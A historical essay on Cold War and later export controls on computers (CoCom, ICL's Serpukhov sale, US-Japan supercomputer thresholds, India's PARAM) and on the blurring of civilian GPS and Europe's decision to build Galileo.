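CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so a single member could block a sale of embargoed goods, and that member was nearly always the United States. In 1977, CoCom turned down 31 of 1,087 requests for exceptions, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. Computers made up 63 percent of the value of the exceptions CoCom approved that year.

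The veto had no legal force. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was more than three times the value of its entire trade with the East, and Congress later passed a law threatening to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods. Washington never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. A member could also go ahead with a vetoed sale by declaring that its national interest required it. A State Department official counted only about a dozen such cases in thirty years, but governments more often avoided a veto by not submitting the sale.

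The claim over American parts gave the United States more leverage, at least over companies that wanted to keep buying them. A British manufacturer that put American components into a computer needed an American re-export licence to ship it to Moscow, as well as CoCom's approval. This applied to ICL, the national computer company Britain formed by merger in 1968. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls based on government archives, names Motorola, Fairchild and Control Data among ICL's suppliers.

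### The Belfort case

In 1967 Britain and France each asked CoCom for permission to help Czechoslovakia manufacture computers. The French seller was Bull-GE, the name Bull used under General Electric's control. The U.S. State Department's confidential bulletin, *Current Economic Developments*, called these the first cases in recent CoCom history to involve the technology for making embargoed goods. American officials objected to both requests. They thought the technology would improve Eastern Europe's own civil and military computers, and that approving it would oblige CoCom to keep approving parts for the factories.

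The United States had more power over the French sale than the British one. It believed that the British design contained no American parts or technology, so it could block that sale only with its CoCom veto. For the French sale, Bull-GE also needed a Commerce licence for its American parts and technology, and a Treasury licence because an American company controlled it. But the American agencies agreed not to use these additional controls, and told the British and French governments so.

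The French replied that they mainly wanted to help a company with an American majority owner, which was a fair point. They said off the record that without the deal Bull-GE's plant at Belfort, in eastern France, would probably close. Only $2.5 million of the $22 million contract needed CoCom's approval, but the veto was also holding up the other $19.5 million.

On 19 September the Americans offered a compromise. Members would consult CoCom before exporting the technology for any embargoed product, including products they could already sell without its approval, but no member would veto these technology exports. France accepted at once, and the other members reserved their positions. In the meantime the American objection still bound both sellers. The British insisted that nobody issue licences until CoCom had finished, apparently because they did not want the French to get ahead of them.

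The State Department expected CoCom to accept the proposal on 6 October. Washington was offering to give up a veto that had annoyed its allies, in exchange for earlier notice of their planned sales. It was also trying to repair relations with France, whose civil nuclear researchers received their 6600 that month.

France had obeyed the veto while it lasted, but by about 1969 it had gone ahead, without CoCom's approval, with a project for CII to make computers in Romania. Plan Calcul had thus given France computer technology to sell that Washington would have preferred it not to sell.

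### Two computers for Serpukhov

Britain's hardest case concerned the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow. The institute had the world's most powerful particle accelerator, and scientists from CERN and the United States took part in experiments there. It ordered two ICL 1906A computers to process the results.

ICL hoped for much more than this contract. Its chairman, John Wall, returned from Moscow in late 1969 believing he could persuade the Soviet Union to base its next commercial computers on ICL's designs instead of IBM's. He expected orders of £50 million to £100 million from Eastern Europe over five years. Wall urged the technology minister, Tony Benn, to keep this from IBM, which he was sure would lobby Washington to delay the licences. Prime Minister Harold Wilson agreed to press the Americans as hard as possible without revealing how much ICL expected to gain.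 If the Americans refused, ministers would consider exporting the machines anyway.

Britain and the United States had tried to prevent such quarrels with an understanding reached in June 1969. Britain could sell all but the most powerful computers to communist countries, but not the knowledge of how to make them, and the United States would not withhold the components. The United States would also consider sales of a few faster machines if military use was unlikely and the buyer accepted checks. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* describes this policy as a way of keeping Britain in CoCom. But the two governments disagreed about what the understanding allowed.

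Washington let ICL supply a computer to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, but in 1970 it vetoed the sale to Serpukhov because the machines contained American parts. British companies suspected that the Americans were protecting their own business. In February 1970, while ICL was still waiting for its licences, The Times reported unconfirmed Soviet orders for five large computers from the American company Burroughs, which would be more powerful than any the West had sold to the Soviet Union. The article is in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971), a file on ICL's sales to communist countries.

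Edward Heath, Wilson's successor, raised the matter with President Nixon in December 1970. The following March he sent a telegram reminding Nixon of his remark that such a sale mattered far more to Britain's smaller economy than to America's. When members of Parliament asked about reports that Nixon wanted on-site inspection and limits on how the computers operated, Heath would not give details (Hansard, 1971). Nixon replied on 12 May that an arrangement should be possible, and the United States formally withdrew its objection on 25 June. On 2 July Heath told Parliament that the sale, worth over £5 million, would include conditions to ensure that the institute used the computers only for peaceful purposes (Hansard, 1971).

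By then Henry Kissinger had presented the British sale to Moscow as an American concession, though Britain had spent months arguing for it. In May he called in the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him that Nixon had decided to allow the sale. In his record of the meeting, published by the Office of the Historian, Kissinger explained that he had learned the decision was already made and "wanted to get some political credit" for it.

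Nixon also asked Britain to support "tight controls" on computers and technology in CoCom's next review of its list. *Swimming with the coelacanth* concludes that Britain accepted American control over know-how in exchange for minor gains in trade. It's hard to tell how far Britain complied. In December 1970 a British official had said the review aimed to remove as many non-strategic items as possible. By late 1971 the United States had refused to let the British company Ferranti build a chip factory in Poland, and there was talk in London of CoCom collapsing. Britain certainly complied in the limited sense of accepting the conditions on the two computers.

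Britain stayed in CoCom partly because it distrusted its competitors. A British official argued in 1971 that, if everyone could sell freely, "we cannot assume that others would be as scrupulous as ourselves". West German officials interviewed for *Multilateral Export Control Policy* in 1979 thought that Japan would be less careful without CoCom, and French officials accused Britain of evading the rules. Each ally accepted some American interference because the system also restrained its rivals.

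When Washington acted alone, it could lose the business to an ally. In July 1978 President Carter refused Sperry-Univac, an American company, a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

### The pipeline

The allies openly defied American export rules in 1982. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even for contracts already signed. The British engineering company John Brown, for example, was to supply turbines based on General Electric's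 technology.

Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to deliver. The British government used a 1980 law that let ministers forbid companies to obey foreign trade rules. In August the French government ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to ship its compressors. Washington cut off supplies of American oil and gas equipment to the companies that shipped, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

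The American legal claim resembled the one that had stopped ICL in 1970, but the political circumstances were different. CoCom had not agreed to embargo pipeline equipment, so Washington wanted the allies to enforce a rule they had never accepted. The ban also broke existing contracts during a recession and obstructed a gas supply they wanted. The allies resented the ban all the more because American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

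France was more accommodating that year over the MT-20 telephone exchange, when it wanted a Cray-1. The compressors were in France and ready to ship, but France could not build a computer like the Cray. A government may therefore defy the United States over one technology and give way over another, depending largely on what it still needs from American companies.

### The arrangement with Japan

Two years after the Defense Department asked Tokyo to slow a possible Fujitsu sale to France, the American and Japanese governments reached a general arrangement. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes it as a safeguard plan for sales to every country except Japan, the United States and Canada, so it covered America's European allies too. In Washington, an interagency group led by Commerce negotiated with manufacturers under informal guidelines,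 and Japan set up a similar system.

The arrangement was meant to curb the spread of nuclear weapons, and it covered many countries outside CoCom's list of communist states. According to Johnston, it worked fairly well at first because few supercomputers were built and a buyer could hardly hide one or run it without the maker's help. But American companies complained that Japan enforced the guidelines more loosely and let Japanese manufacturers sell in markets closed to American ones.

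The United States and Japan revised the arrangement several times. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, Fitzwater (1991) announced simpler procedures for sales to many friendly countries. For sales to countries that worried them, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two governments would require strict safeguards and consult each other each time. They also hoped for help from European countries that were starting to make supercomputers. Britain had been a major manufacturer when it argued with Washington over ICL's computers. Now the two governments consulted it, but it had no real part in writing the rules.

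By the mid-1990s the United States wanted looser controls than Japan did. In 1993 it raised the speed threshold for counting a computer as a supercomputer about tenfold. Japan protested and accepted only a smaller increase. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, wanted Japan to resist. Its *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995) quotes a State Department memo proposing that the United States consider ending the arrangement if Japan would not agree to an acceptable level.

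*Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (Odessey, 1995) reports that American companies accused Japan of stalling to protect its own manufacturers from stronger American ones. In the 1980s they had accused Japan of being too lax, so they seem to have objected to whatever Japanese policy cost them sales. Japan may well have had both security and commercial reasons for keeping the lower limit. In December 1995 American officials announced that the talks had succeeded, but would not say whether Japan had accepted their new rules.

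Britain had negotiated over exceptions for its own sales, but Japan could bargain over the rules themselves because it made supercomputers. If Japan abandoned the arrangement, buyers could go to Fujitsu or NEC whenever Washington refused them a Cray.

### Control by speed

The United States and Japan had to agree on which computers were supercomputers. A 1988 American law set the limit at 160 million floating-point operations (calculations with numbers that have a decimal point) per second. In 1990 the Commerce Department replaced this with limits of 100, 150 and 300 million for different groups of countries. The 1991 agreement with Japan set the limit at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a new measure.

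A company could work out a computer's MTOPS from the design of its processors without running a program. It multiplied the number of operations per second each processor's design allowed by 1/3 + w/96, where w is the length of the numbers in bits, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds. It then combined the results for all the processors. The method was simple and hard to cheat, but it left out the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory, so two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on real work.

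From January 1996 the limits also depended on the buyer's country. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe four tiers:

- The first included Canada, Western Europe, Japan and Australia, which could buy any computer without an individual licence.
- The second included South America, South Africa and much of South-East Asia, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS.
- The third included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, and everyone needed one above 7,000.
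- The fourth, which included Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, could expect a refusal.

France was in the first tier. Thirty years after refusing France a CDC 6600, the United States no longer limited its main allies' access to computers and relied on them not to pass the machines on.

The limits then rose quickly. The table shows when governments set or announced them, though some took effect later.

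| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civil buyers in the third tier |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civil buyers in the third tier |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civil buyers in the third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Third tier |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Third tier |
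| January 2002 | 190,000 | Third tier |

Between 1996 and 2002 the limit for the third tier rose 27-fold, doubling about every fifteen months. Officials raised it mostly to keep up with ordinary computers. By 1993 the 195 MTOPS limit already covered some desktop workstations, which nobody had thought of as supercomputers two years earlier. American manufacturers wanted to sell these workstations freely. According to Tech Monitor, their trade association argued that companies in Taiwan, India and South Korea could build computers of up to 210 MTOPS and were taking sales from American firms.

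In January 2002 the Bush administration raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, reportedly because of Intel's Itanium chip. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, more than three times the 1996 limit for military buyers in the third tier. A popular server design used 32 of them and reached 190,000 MTOPS, more than twice the previous limit. The new limit let companies sell that server to China without an individual licence. By 2004 ordinary new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and the faster ones would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rules.

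The administration followed the market because a limit on goods that anyone can buy elsewhere is hard to enforce. *Building on the Basics*, a study that the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned in 1995, recommended basing the limits on what the government could realistically control and which speeds mattered for important military work. This method fails if computers that anyone can buy are fast enough for weapons design. The designers of the F-22, America's most advanced fighter, had used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1996 a civil buyer in China could import a computer seven times as fast without a licence. Congress's auditors complained that officials were raising the limits because faster computers were available, without working out how this would affect security.

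A buyer could also connect several computers that were each below the limit. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. To prevent it, the limit on single machines would have had to be low enough to cover most office computers.

End-use conditions also worked poorly in countries that did not want inspectors. Russia evaded American licensing to get 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Washington first demanded the computers back, but after two years of talks it agreed that Russia could move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. In January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections in China, some of them for computers that were by then too slow to need a licence.

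In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group that had succeeded CoCom, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance. The United States put it into its own rules in April 2006. The calculation is a weighted sum:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is the highest rate at which a processor can do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. The new limit for the third tier was 0.75. An ordinary server chip that can do 8 billion such operations a second counts as 0.0024, so a computer would need 313 of them to exceed the limit, or 105 vector processors of the same speed.

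The weights reflect a real difference, since vector processors usually came closer to their maximum speed on scientific work. They also made the rule strictest for specialised supercomputers and more lenient for large groups of common chips. This was sensible because few companies made the specialised machines, so the government could still hope to control them. But the rule still measured theoretical speed, so ordinary processors would in time exceed the new limit as they had the old ones. American controls on AI chips also set limits by theoretical performance.

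### India and the PARAM

India was neither an ally of the United States nor a member of CoCom. It had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Refusing India therefore carried less political risk for Washington than refusing France, and India could not appeal to an alliance.

In the mid-1980s India asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 to forecast the monsoon. After long negotiations Washington would approve only the single-processor X-MP/14, and Cray delivered a machine to the Indian weather service at the end of the decade. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore then ordered another X-MP for $10 million. Cray built it, but American officials spent two years arguing over how to keep it away from weapons work. India gave up on the deal in December 1992, according to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993). The design was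 eleven years old by then and Cray could not find another buyer, so it used the machine to test replacement parts.

India had its own supercomputer by that time. In 1988 the government had founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The government had set aside $10 million for the work, about the price of one Cray. Auerbach attributes the programme to Indian frustration with American licensing. Frustration over the weather computer could plausibly have prompted the programme, but the dispute over the Bangalore machine came too late to have done so. The PARAM may instead have influenced that dispute, because once India had it, India could give up the Bangalore deal.

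C-DAC connected many cheap processors and divided each calculation among them, a technique that the American limits had trouble covering. The PARAM 8000 used transputers, chips with built-in links to other chips. They came from Inmos, a British company that by then belonged to what is now STMicroelectronics. Later models added Intel processors. India designed the computer and much of its software but depended on European and American companies for the processors, as Bull does today.

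In 1993 the latest PARAM had up to 256 processors and was reportedly 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than the best Crays. Auerbach does not explain the comparison, but it probably used theoretical maximum speeds. If so, each of the 256 processors was about a ninth as fast as the Cray, and users benefited only if they could keep most of the processors busy.

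On real work, the PARAM's advantage over the Cray depended on how much of the program its processors could share. If n processors can share a fraction p of the work and a single processor must do the rest, the program runs 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as it would on one processor. With 256 processors and 90 percent of the work shared, the gain is slightly less than tenfold, so the PARAM would only have matched the Cray. With 99 percent shared, the gain is 72-fold, and the PARAM would have been nearly eight times as fast. These figures overstate the PARAM's speed because they ignore the time its processors spent exchanging data, but they also overstate the Cray's because they assume it always ran at full speed.

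Programmers had to rewrite their software to divide the work among the PARAM's processors, whereas a program written for one Cray would usually run on another. This helps explain why the PARAM did not replace the Cray in India, where weather forecasters bought Cray computers again in the 2000s. Abroad, the PARAM's main attraction was its price of $350,000, although that probably did not buy the largest model. Its 14 buyers included two Russian research institutes and universities in Canada, Britain and Germany.

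Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, said that India's having to develop its own computer "vindicates" American policy, and that a person's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. The argument has some merit, because a buyer who is refused a dangerous product loses time and has to use scarce engineers, even if he manages to make a worse one.

But the PARAM was much more useful for the work that worried Milhollin than the comparison to a pistol implies. In Monte Carlo modelling the computer can track each particle separately, so many processors can share almost all the work. Mesh calculations also divide fairly well, though the processors must exchange more data. The PARAM therefore probably compared better with a Cray on these problems than on many ordinary ones, although Indian scientists would still have needed time to rewrite and check their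 programs.

Washington also lost any say in how India used the PARAM, which India could give to its weapons designers or sell to Iran. American conditions did apply to the weather service's Cray, and they seem to have had some effect. In May 1992 The Times of India reported that engineers working on a fighter aircraft and missiles had been unable to use that machine for urgent calculations. Cray, which wanted to sell computers, cited the report as proof that safeguards worked. One newspaper report is limited evidence, but it is better than anything available for the civil 6600 in France.

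Milhollin could answer that approving the Bangalore Cray would not have prevented any of this. C-DAC was already at work when India ordered the Cray, so India would probably have had both the Cray and the PARAM by the early 1990s. Lisa Kjaer, who ran Cray's trade office in Washington, said the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own companies. That criticism applies better to the refusal of the X-MP/24 in the 1980s, when India had no programme of comparable size.

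Milhollin's conclusion depends on whether the refusals delayed Indian weapons, and there is little evidence that they did. India had only the data from its 1974 test, so its designers could not have learned much about a hydrogen bomb by simulation alone, even on the best Cray. In May 1998 India tested several devices, one of which it described as thermonuclear. The refusals forced India to build a computer, but the policy was justified only if they also slowed or weakened India's nuclear programme.

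The refusals did not change India's nuclear policy, but they helped produce a lasting ability to design supercomputers. C-DAC still builds PARAMs, though with foreign processors. India gained this ability within about three years for about $10 million, while CII spent far more and never built its very large computer. India was probably no more determined than France had been, but C-DAC could buy its processors, as Bull later did. CII would have had to design its own.

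## The deliberate blurring of civilian GPS and Europe's decision to build Galileo

Once a buyer had an American supercomputer, Washington could do little to stop it running. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is instead a service that the US government broadcasts free to the whole world. The government can change the signal at any time, much as a company can switch off an online service today. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, for allies as well as adversaries. Europe later built its own system, Galileo. The dates suggest that the blurring of GPS was at best a small part of the reason, although people often explain Galileo as a response to it.

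### How the blurring worked

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect. Receivers usually have cheap clocks, so they use a fourth satellite to work out the clock error. A timing error of 80 billionths of a second changes the measured distance by 24 metres.

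The US military blurred the civilian signal with a feature called selective availability. It varied the satellites' clocks by small, constantly changing amounts, an error known as dither, and could also broadcast slightly false orbits, known as epsilon. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study by American scientists and engineers, this limited civilians to an accuracy of about 100 metres, 95 percent of the time. Military receivers with the right encryption keys removed these errors and were accurate to about 21 metres.

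NATO and Australian forces had such receivers, according to a GPS manual reproduced by SatSleuth. Washington therefore gave allied forces the better signal and withheld it from civilians, both allied and American. When it refused computers to France, by contrast, it was withholding help from an ally's weapons programme. The American military sometimes reduced the blurring because it did not have enough of the special receivers itself.

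The National Research Council listed the typical errors in a measured distance. Selective availability added 24 metres, the upper atmosphere 7, ordinary clock and orbit errors 3.6, receiver noise 1.5, echoes 1.2 and the lower atmosphere 0.7. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

With selective availability: √(24² + 7² + 3.6² + 1.5² + 1.2² + 0.7²) ≈ 25.3 metres

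Without it: √(7² + 3.6² + 1.5² + 1.2² + 0.7²) ≈ 8.1 metres

An error in position is larger than the error in each distance, by a factor that depends on how the satellites are spread across the sky. If that factor is two, and we double the result to cover about 95 percent of readings, the errors come to roughly 101 metres with the blurring and 33 metres without it, close to the official 100 metres and the 30 or so that the Council expected. The Council's estimate was cautious, since receivers tested with the blurring off had been accurate to between 5 and 10 metres.

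### How civilians got round it

Civilians could remove most of the deliberate error without the encryption keys, with a method called differential GPS. It needs a station with a receiver at a point whose position surveyors have measured. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *How NDGPS Works*, the station measures its distance to each satellite, compares it with the distance expected from its known position, and broadcasts the difference.

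Suppose a station is 21,000,000 metres from a satellite but its receiver measures 21,000,040. The station broadcasts a correction of 40 metres. A nearby ship is 21,030,000 metres from the same satellite but measures 21,030,042. Subtracting 40 reduces the ship's error from 42 metres to 2. The last 2 metres come from the ship's receiver, so the station cannot correct them. The station sends a separate correction for every satellite it can receive, because each has its own deliberate clock error, and another satellite might be 25 metres out in the other direction.

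The method works because the same false signal reaches both receivers. The station can correct the 40-metre error without separating out the deliberate part, and any increase in that part would be included in the correction.

It does have limits. A false orbit produces slightly different errors at different places, so part of that error remains after the correction, although the manual on SatSleuth describes this part as normally small. Corrections also go out of date. The National Research Council calculated how long one would last without the blurring, when a satellite's clock drifts by only about five parts in ten trillion. If users can tolerate an extra error of 0.2 metres, the correction lasts

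0.2 / (3 × 10⁸ × 5 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1,333 seconds,

or 22 minutes. With the clocks deliberately varying, stations had to send corrections far more often. This used up radio capacity, but it was not a serious obstacle.

The US government ran one of the largest correction services. In the mid-1990s the Coast Guard was setting up 50 stations around the American coast and the Great Lakes. The National Academies reported that its signal could give a position to within 1.5 metres up to 460 kilometres from a station. The government was thus paying both to blur the civilian signal and to correct it, and the corrected signal was more accurate than the military one. Allies could also run correction services. Canada's coast guard ran one accurate to 10 metres, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada.

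The Pentagon argued that the blurring still helped because adversaries were more likely to use the simple civilian signal than to set up differential equipment, and because American forces could jam or destroy any correction stations in a war. The National Research Council reasoned, however, that an enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also operate a differential system and hide it. Russia's navigation system, GLONASS, was nearly complete and did not blur its civilian signal. An attacker could also do a lot of damage even with an error of 100 metres. The Council concluded that the policy "ultimately will fail" and that American forces should instead learn to jam all useful signals in a war zone.

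Civilians outside the reach of a correction service still had the blurred signal, and those within reach had to pay for equipment and sometimes a subscription. Car navigation needed accuracy of 5 to 20 metres, so it depended on corrections that it would hardly have needed without the blurring. Some telephone companies hesitated to use GPS even for timing, where it was already accurate enough, partly because of the blurring. The policy caused civilians these problems even though the users it was aimed at could easily get round it.

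### Why the United States stopped

In 1995 the National Research Council recommended turning off the blurring, known as selective availability, immediately and removing it permanently after three years. One reason it gave was that this could "potentially forestall the development of rival satellite navigation systems." In a joint study quoted by Lopez, the Council and the National Academy of Public Administration warned that selective availability "sustains foreign doubts" about America's commitment to GPS as a global service.

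Congress then pressured the Pentagon. UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* reproduces a provision barring the secretary of defense from using selective availability after 1 May 1996 unless he submitted a plan for other ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. In March 1996 President Clinton committed the United States to ending the practice by 2006, with annual reviews from 2000.

Clinton ended the blurring at the first opportunity, announcing in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that it would stop at midnight on 1 May. Threat assessments had found that ending it would have "minimal impact on national security", and the military had shown that it could deny GPS signals in one region when necessary, whereas selective availability affected the whole world at once. Money was also at stake. A White House fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian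 Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), forecast that the market for GPS applications would grow from $8 billion to more than $16 billion within three years.

The satellites could still blur the civilian signal, so for several years civilians had only the government's promise not to do it. The government repeated the promise six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but added in the same notice that GPS remained "responsive to the National Command Authorities", meaning the president and the secretary of defense. Both statements appear on the government's page *Selective Availability*. In September 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the blurring feature. This was a stronger commitment than a promise, because no later president could use the feature on those satellites.

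Ending the deliberate blurring did not rule out a complete cut-off. In December 2004 President George W. Bush signed a new navigation policy. *US to shut down GPS in crisis* (2004) reported that the policy had led to an order to plan for shutting down civil use of GPS in certain emergencies. Users who feared losing the signal altogether therefore had little reason to be reassured by its improved accuracy.

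### Whether the blurring caused Galileo

*U.S.-EU Summit*, an American fact sheet in Times Higher Education on the later agreement with Europe, dates the European Union's decision to pursue its own system to 1998. The United States was still blurring the signal then, so the blurring could have helped start the project. But Clinton had already promised to stop by 2006, and Europe could hardly have expected to complete its own system much earlier. A planner who cared only about accuracy could have waited, or built more differential stations for a small fraction of the cost.

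The later dates are harder to reconcile with the usual story that the blurring was the main reason for Galileo. European transport ministers met on 7 December 2001 and failed to agree on the project, according to Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*. By then the civilian signal had been accurate for nineteen months, which should have badly weakened the case for Galileo if the usual story were right. It may have weakened the case a little, given how long the ministers hesitated, but they still approved the money for the development phase in March 2002.

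The possibility of a cut-off fits these dates better and also explains part of Galileo's design, which was to include an encrypted signal for governments, the Public Regulated Service. In a statement from about the same time, which Times Higher Education published as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, the European Commission said that one task of this service was to keep police, civil protection and defence users supplied in a crisis when others "may have been denied access". A separate encrypted system makes sense only for users who fear that someone will jam or withdraw the ordinary signal, since fixing a blurred signal doesn't require one.

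The Commission thought Europe would also want to deny Galileo's open signals to an enemy while keeping its own service running. European Sources Online reported in 2002 that a security board of member states would decide on any withdrawal of the signals. Europe therefore objected less to the ability to cut off satellite signals than to American control over it.

Industrial policy was at least as important. The Commission accused Washington of trying to protect a "world monopoly on secure navigation services", a complaint as much about markets as about security. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported a warning from Jacques Chirac, the French president, that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects. His argument resembled de Gaulle's about computers, and it applied no matter how accurate GPS became. European companies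 also wanted a share of a market that American officials expected to double.

These motives were connected. Selective availability had shown civilian users every day that the American military controlled the signal. This must have made a cut-off easier to believe in, and companies selling navigation equipment could use it to argue for a European system. The National Research Council may therefore have been right that ending selective availability in 1995 would have improved the chances of avoiding a rival system. By the time Clinton decided to end it, Europe had committed itself politically, and many officials and companies had an interest in continuing.

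Europe would probably have built Galileo even without the blurring, though perhaps later. Similarly, the embargo strengthened an industrial case for Plan Calcul that already existed. Council papers from 1998 and 1999 would be the best test of this judgement about Galileo. If ministers mainly discussed accuracy, the blurring mattered more than I suggest here, but the Commission's 2001 statement was about access and monopoly.

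### The American letter and the 2004 agreement

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy secretary of defense, wrote to European defence ministers about Galileo. A British minister confirmed in Hansard (2002) that Wolfowitz wrote the letter, which The Independent attributed to his superior, Donald Rumsfeld. The minister also confirmed that Rumsfeld raised the subject in person the following June.

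Wolfowitz was worried about Galileo's radio frequencies. The United States was preparing M-code, a new encrypted military GPS signal, and Europe was considering putting Galileo signals in the same part of the spectrum. In a war, American forces would want to jam the enemy's navigation while keeping their own, but if the two signals overlapped, jamming Galileo would also jam M-code. Wolfowitz asked the ministers to keep Galileo out of that spectrum and to pass on his concerns to their transport colleagues before the meeting of 7 December. He also thought that "acceptable solutions can be found", so, judging by the letter, he opposed a choice of signal and not the whole project. The Commission, noting the timing, had the impression that the letter's main purpose was to protect the American monopoly.

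The dispute lasted two and a half years. According to an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop, Ralph Braibanti, head of the American delegation, visited Rome in July 2003 and tried to interest the Italian foreign ministry in a political solution. The ministry's political director, Gianfranco Aragona, did not think the dispute was ready for one. He also refused to hold classified talks in NATO and insisted that only the United States and the European Community take part. NATO would have been a convenient place for Washington to argue that Galileo endangered the alliance.

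The two sides signed an agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. EUR-Lex's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011) gives the technical solution in an annex. The signals share a centre frequency of 1,575.42 megahertz, but several of them use a modulation that moves most of the power into two peaks, one on each side of the centre. The peaks are roughly this far away:

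| Signal | Distance of peaks from the centre |
|---|---|
| Galileo's open service and the future civilian GPS signal | 1 megahertz |
| GPS military signal (M-code) | 10 megahertz |
| Galileo's encrypted government service | 15 megahertz |

American forces can therefore block the open signals of both systems by jamming a narrow band in the middle, which leaves most of the power of both encrypted signals untouched. They can also jam Galileo's encrypted signal with much less harm to M-code than if the two signals peaked at the same frequencies.

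Europe made its largest concessions on security. It accepted a signal plan that met American requirements, and the criteria for judging the plan were in classified documents that only member states with a suitable security agreement with Washington could access in full. Either side must notify the other before changing its signals, and the other has three months to object. Europe also agreed to consult the United States before requiring anyone to use a particular navigation system, a useful protection for American manufacturers.

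In return, the United States accepted that Europe would have a rival system with its own encrypted service. It also agreed to add a civilian signal to GPS with the same basic design as Galileo's, so that one cheap receiver could use both. *Galileo GPS Agreement*, Galileo GNSS's copy of the Commission's press release, quotes the Commission's vice-president, Loyola de Palacio, as saying that this would let Galileo become "the world standard" for civil and commercial use. In its own fact sheet, the United States stressed that Galileo would not harm the ability of American and NATO forces to fight over navigation signals. Both claims were reasonable, since each side had got what it cared about most.

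Both sides also promised not to "unduly disrupt or degrade" civilian signals, but the promise does not apply within areas of military operations. Another article forbids restrictions on access to the open services "except for reasons of national security", and either side can leave the agreement on a year's notice. A European government that feared a cut-off would still have had reason to want its own satellites.

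The agreement is an unusually clear case of compliance, because Europe changed a specific design at the United States' request and signed a dated document that says so. But Europe gave way on the signal in order to keep the system. The United States largely succeeded if Wolfowitz meant what he wrote, but it failed if the Commission was right that Washington really wanted to stop Galileo.

### What Europe built

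Galileo was late and expensive. The Independent put its cost at 3.4 billion euros when the project was still under debate. Governments had hoped that private companies would pay for much of the deployment, but talks with them collapsed in 2007 and the public paid instead. For 2014 to 2020 alone, the EU set aside about 7 billion euros for Galileo and EGNOS, a smaller European system that broadcasts corrections to GPS. The later figure also includes running costs, but the first estimate was still clearly far too low.

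The industrial motive for Galileo was not enough to secure private financing. Satellite navigation was a growing business, but it was hard to charge for a signal when the American one was free. European firms could profit from building satellites and receivers, but only governments had a reason to pay for the constellation.

The European Space Agency (ESA) expected combined services with GPS to begin in 2011, according to its old page *Galileo services*. Galileo's initial services began in December 2016, eighteen years after the decision to pursue the project. ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) reports that the latest pair entered service in May and July 2026, and that four first-generation satellites are still to be launched.

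ESA describes Galileo as the most precise satellite navigation system in the world and says it has more than five billion smartphone users. A free high-accuracy service, introduced in 2023, aims for accuracy of about 20 centimetres with a suitable receiver. A phone in a city street is much less accurate because buildings block and reflect the signals, but having more satellites to choose from helps.

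The number of Galileo users is weak evidence that Europeans prefer it, because most people with a Galileo phone never chose the system. Their phones use it together with GPS, and every smartphone sold in the EU's single market can now receive it. People can use Galileo without giving up GPS, which is still an advantage over Plan Calcul. That program failed in the market because customers had to give up an IBM computer to buy a French one.

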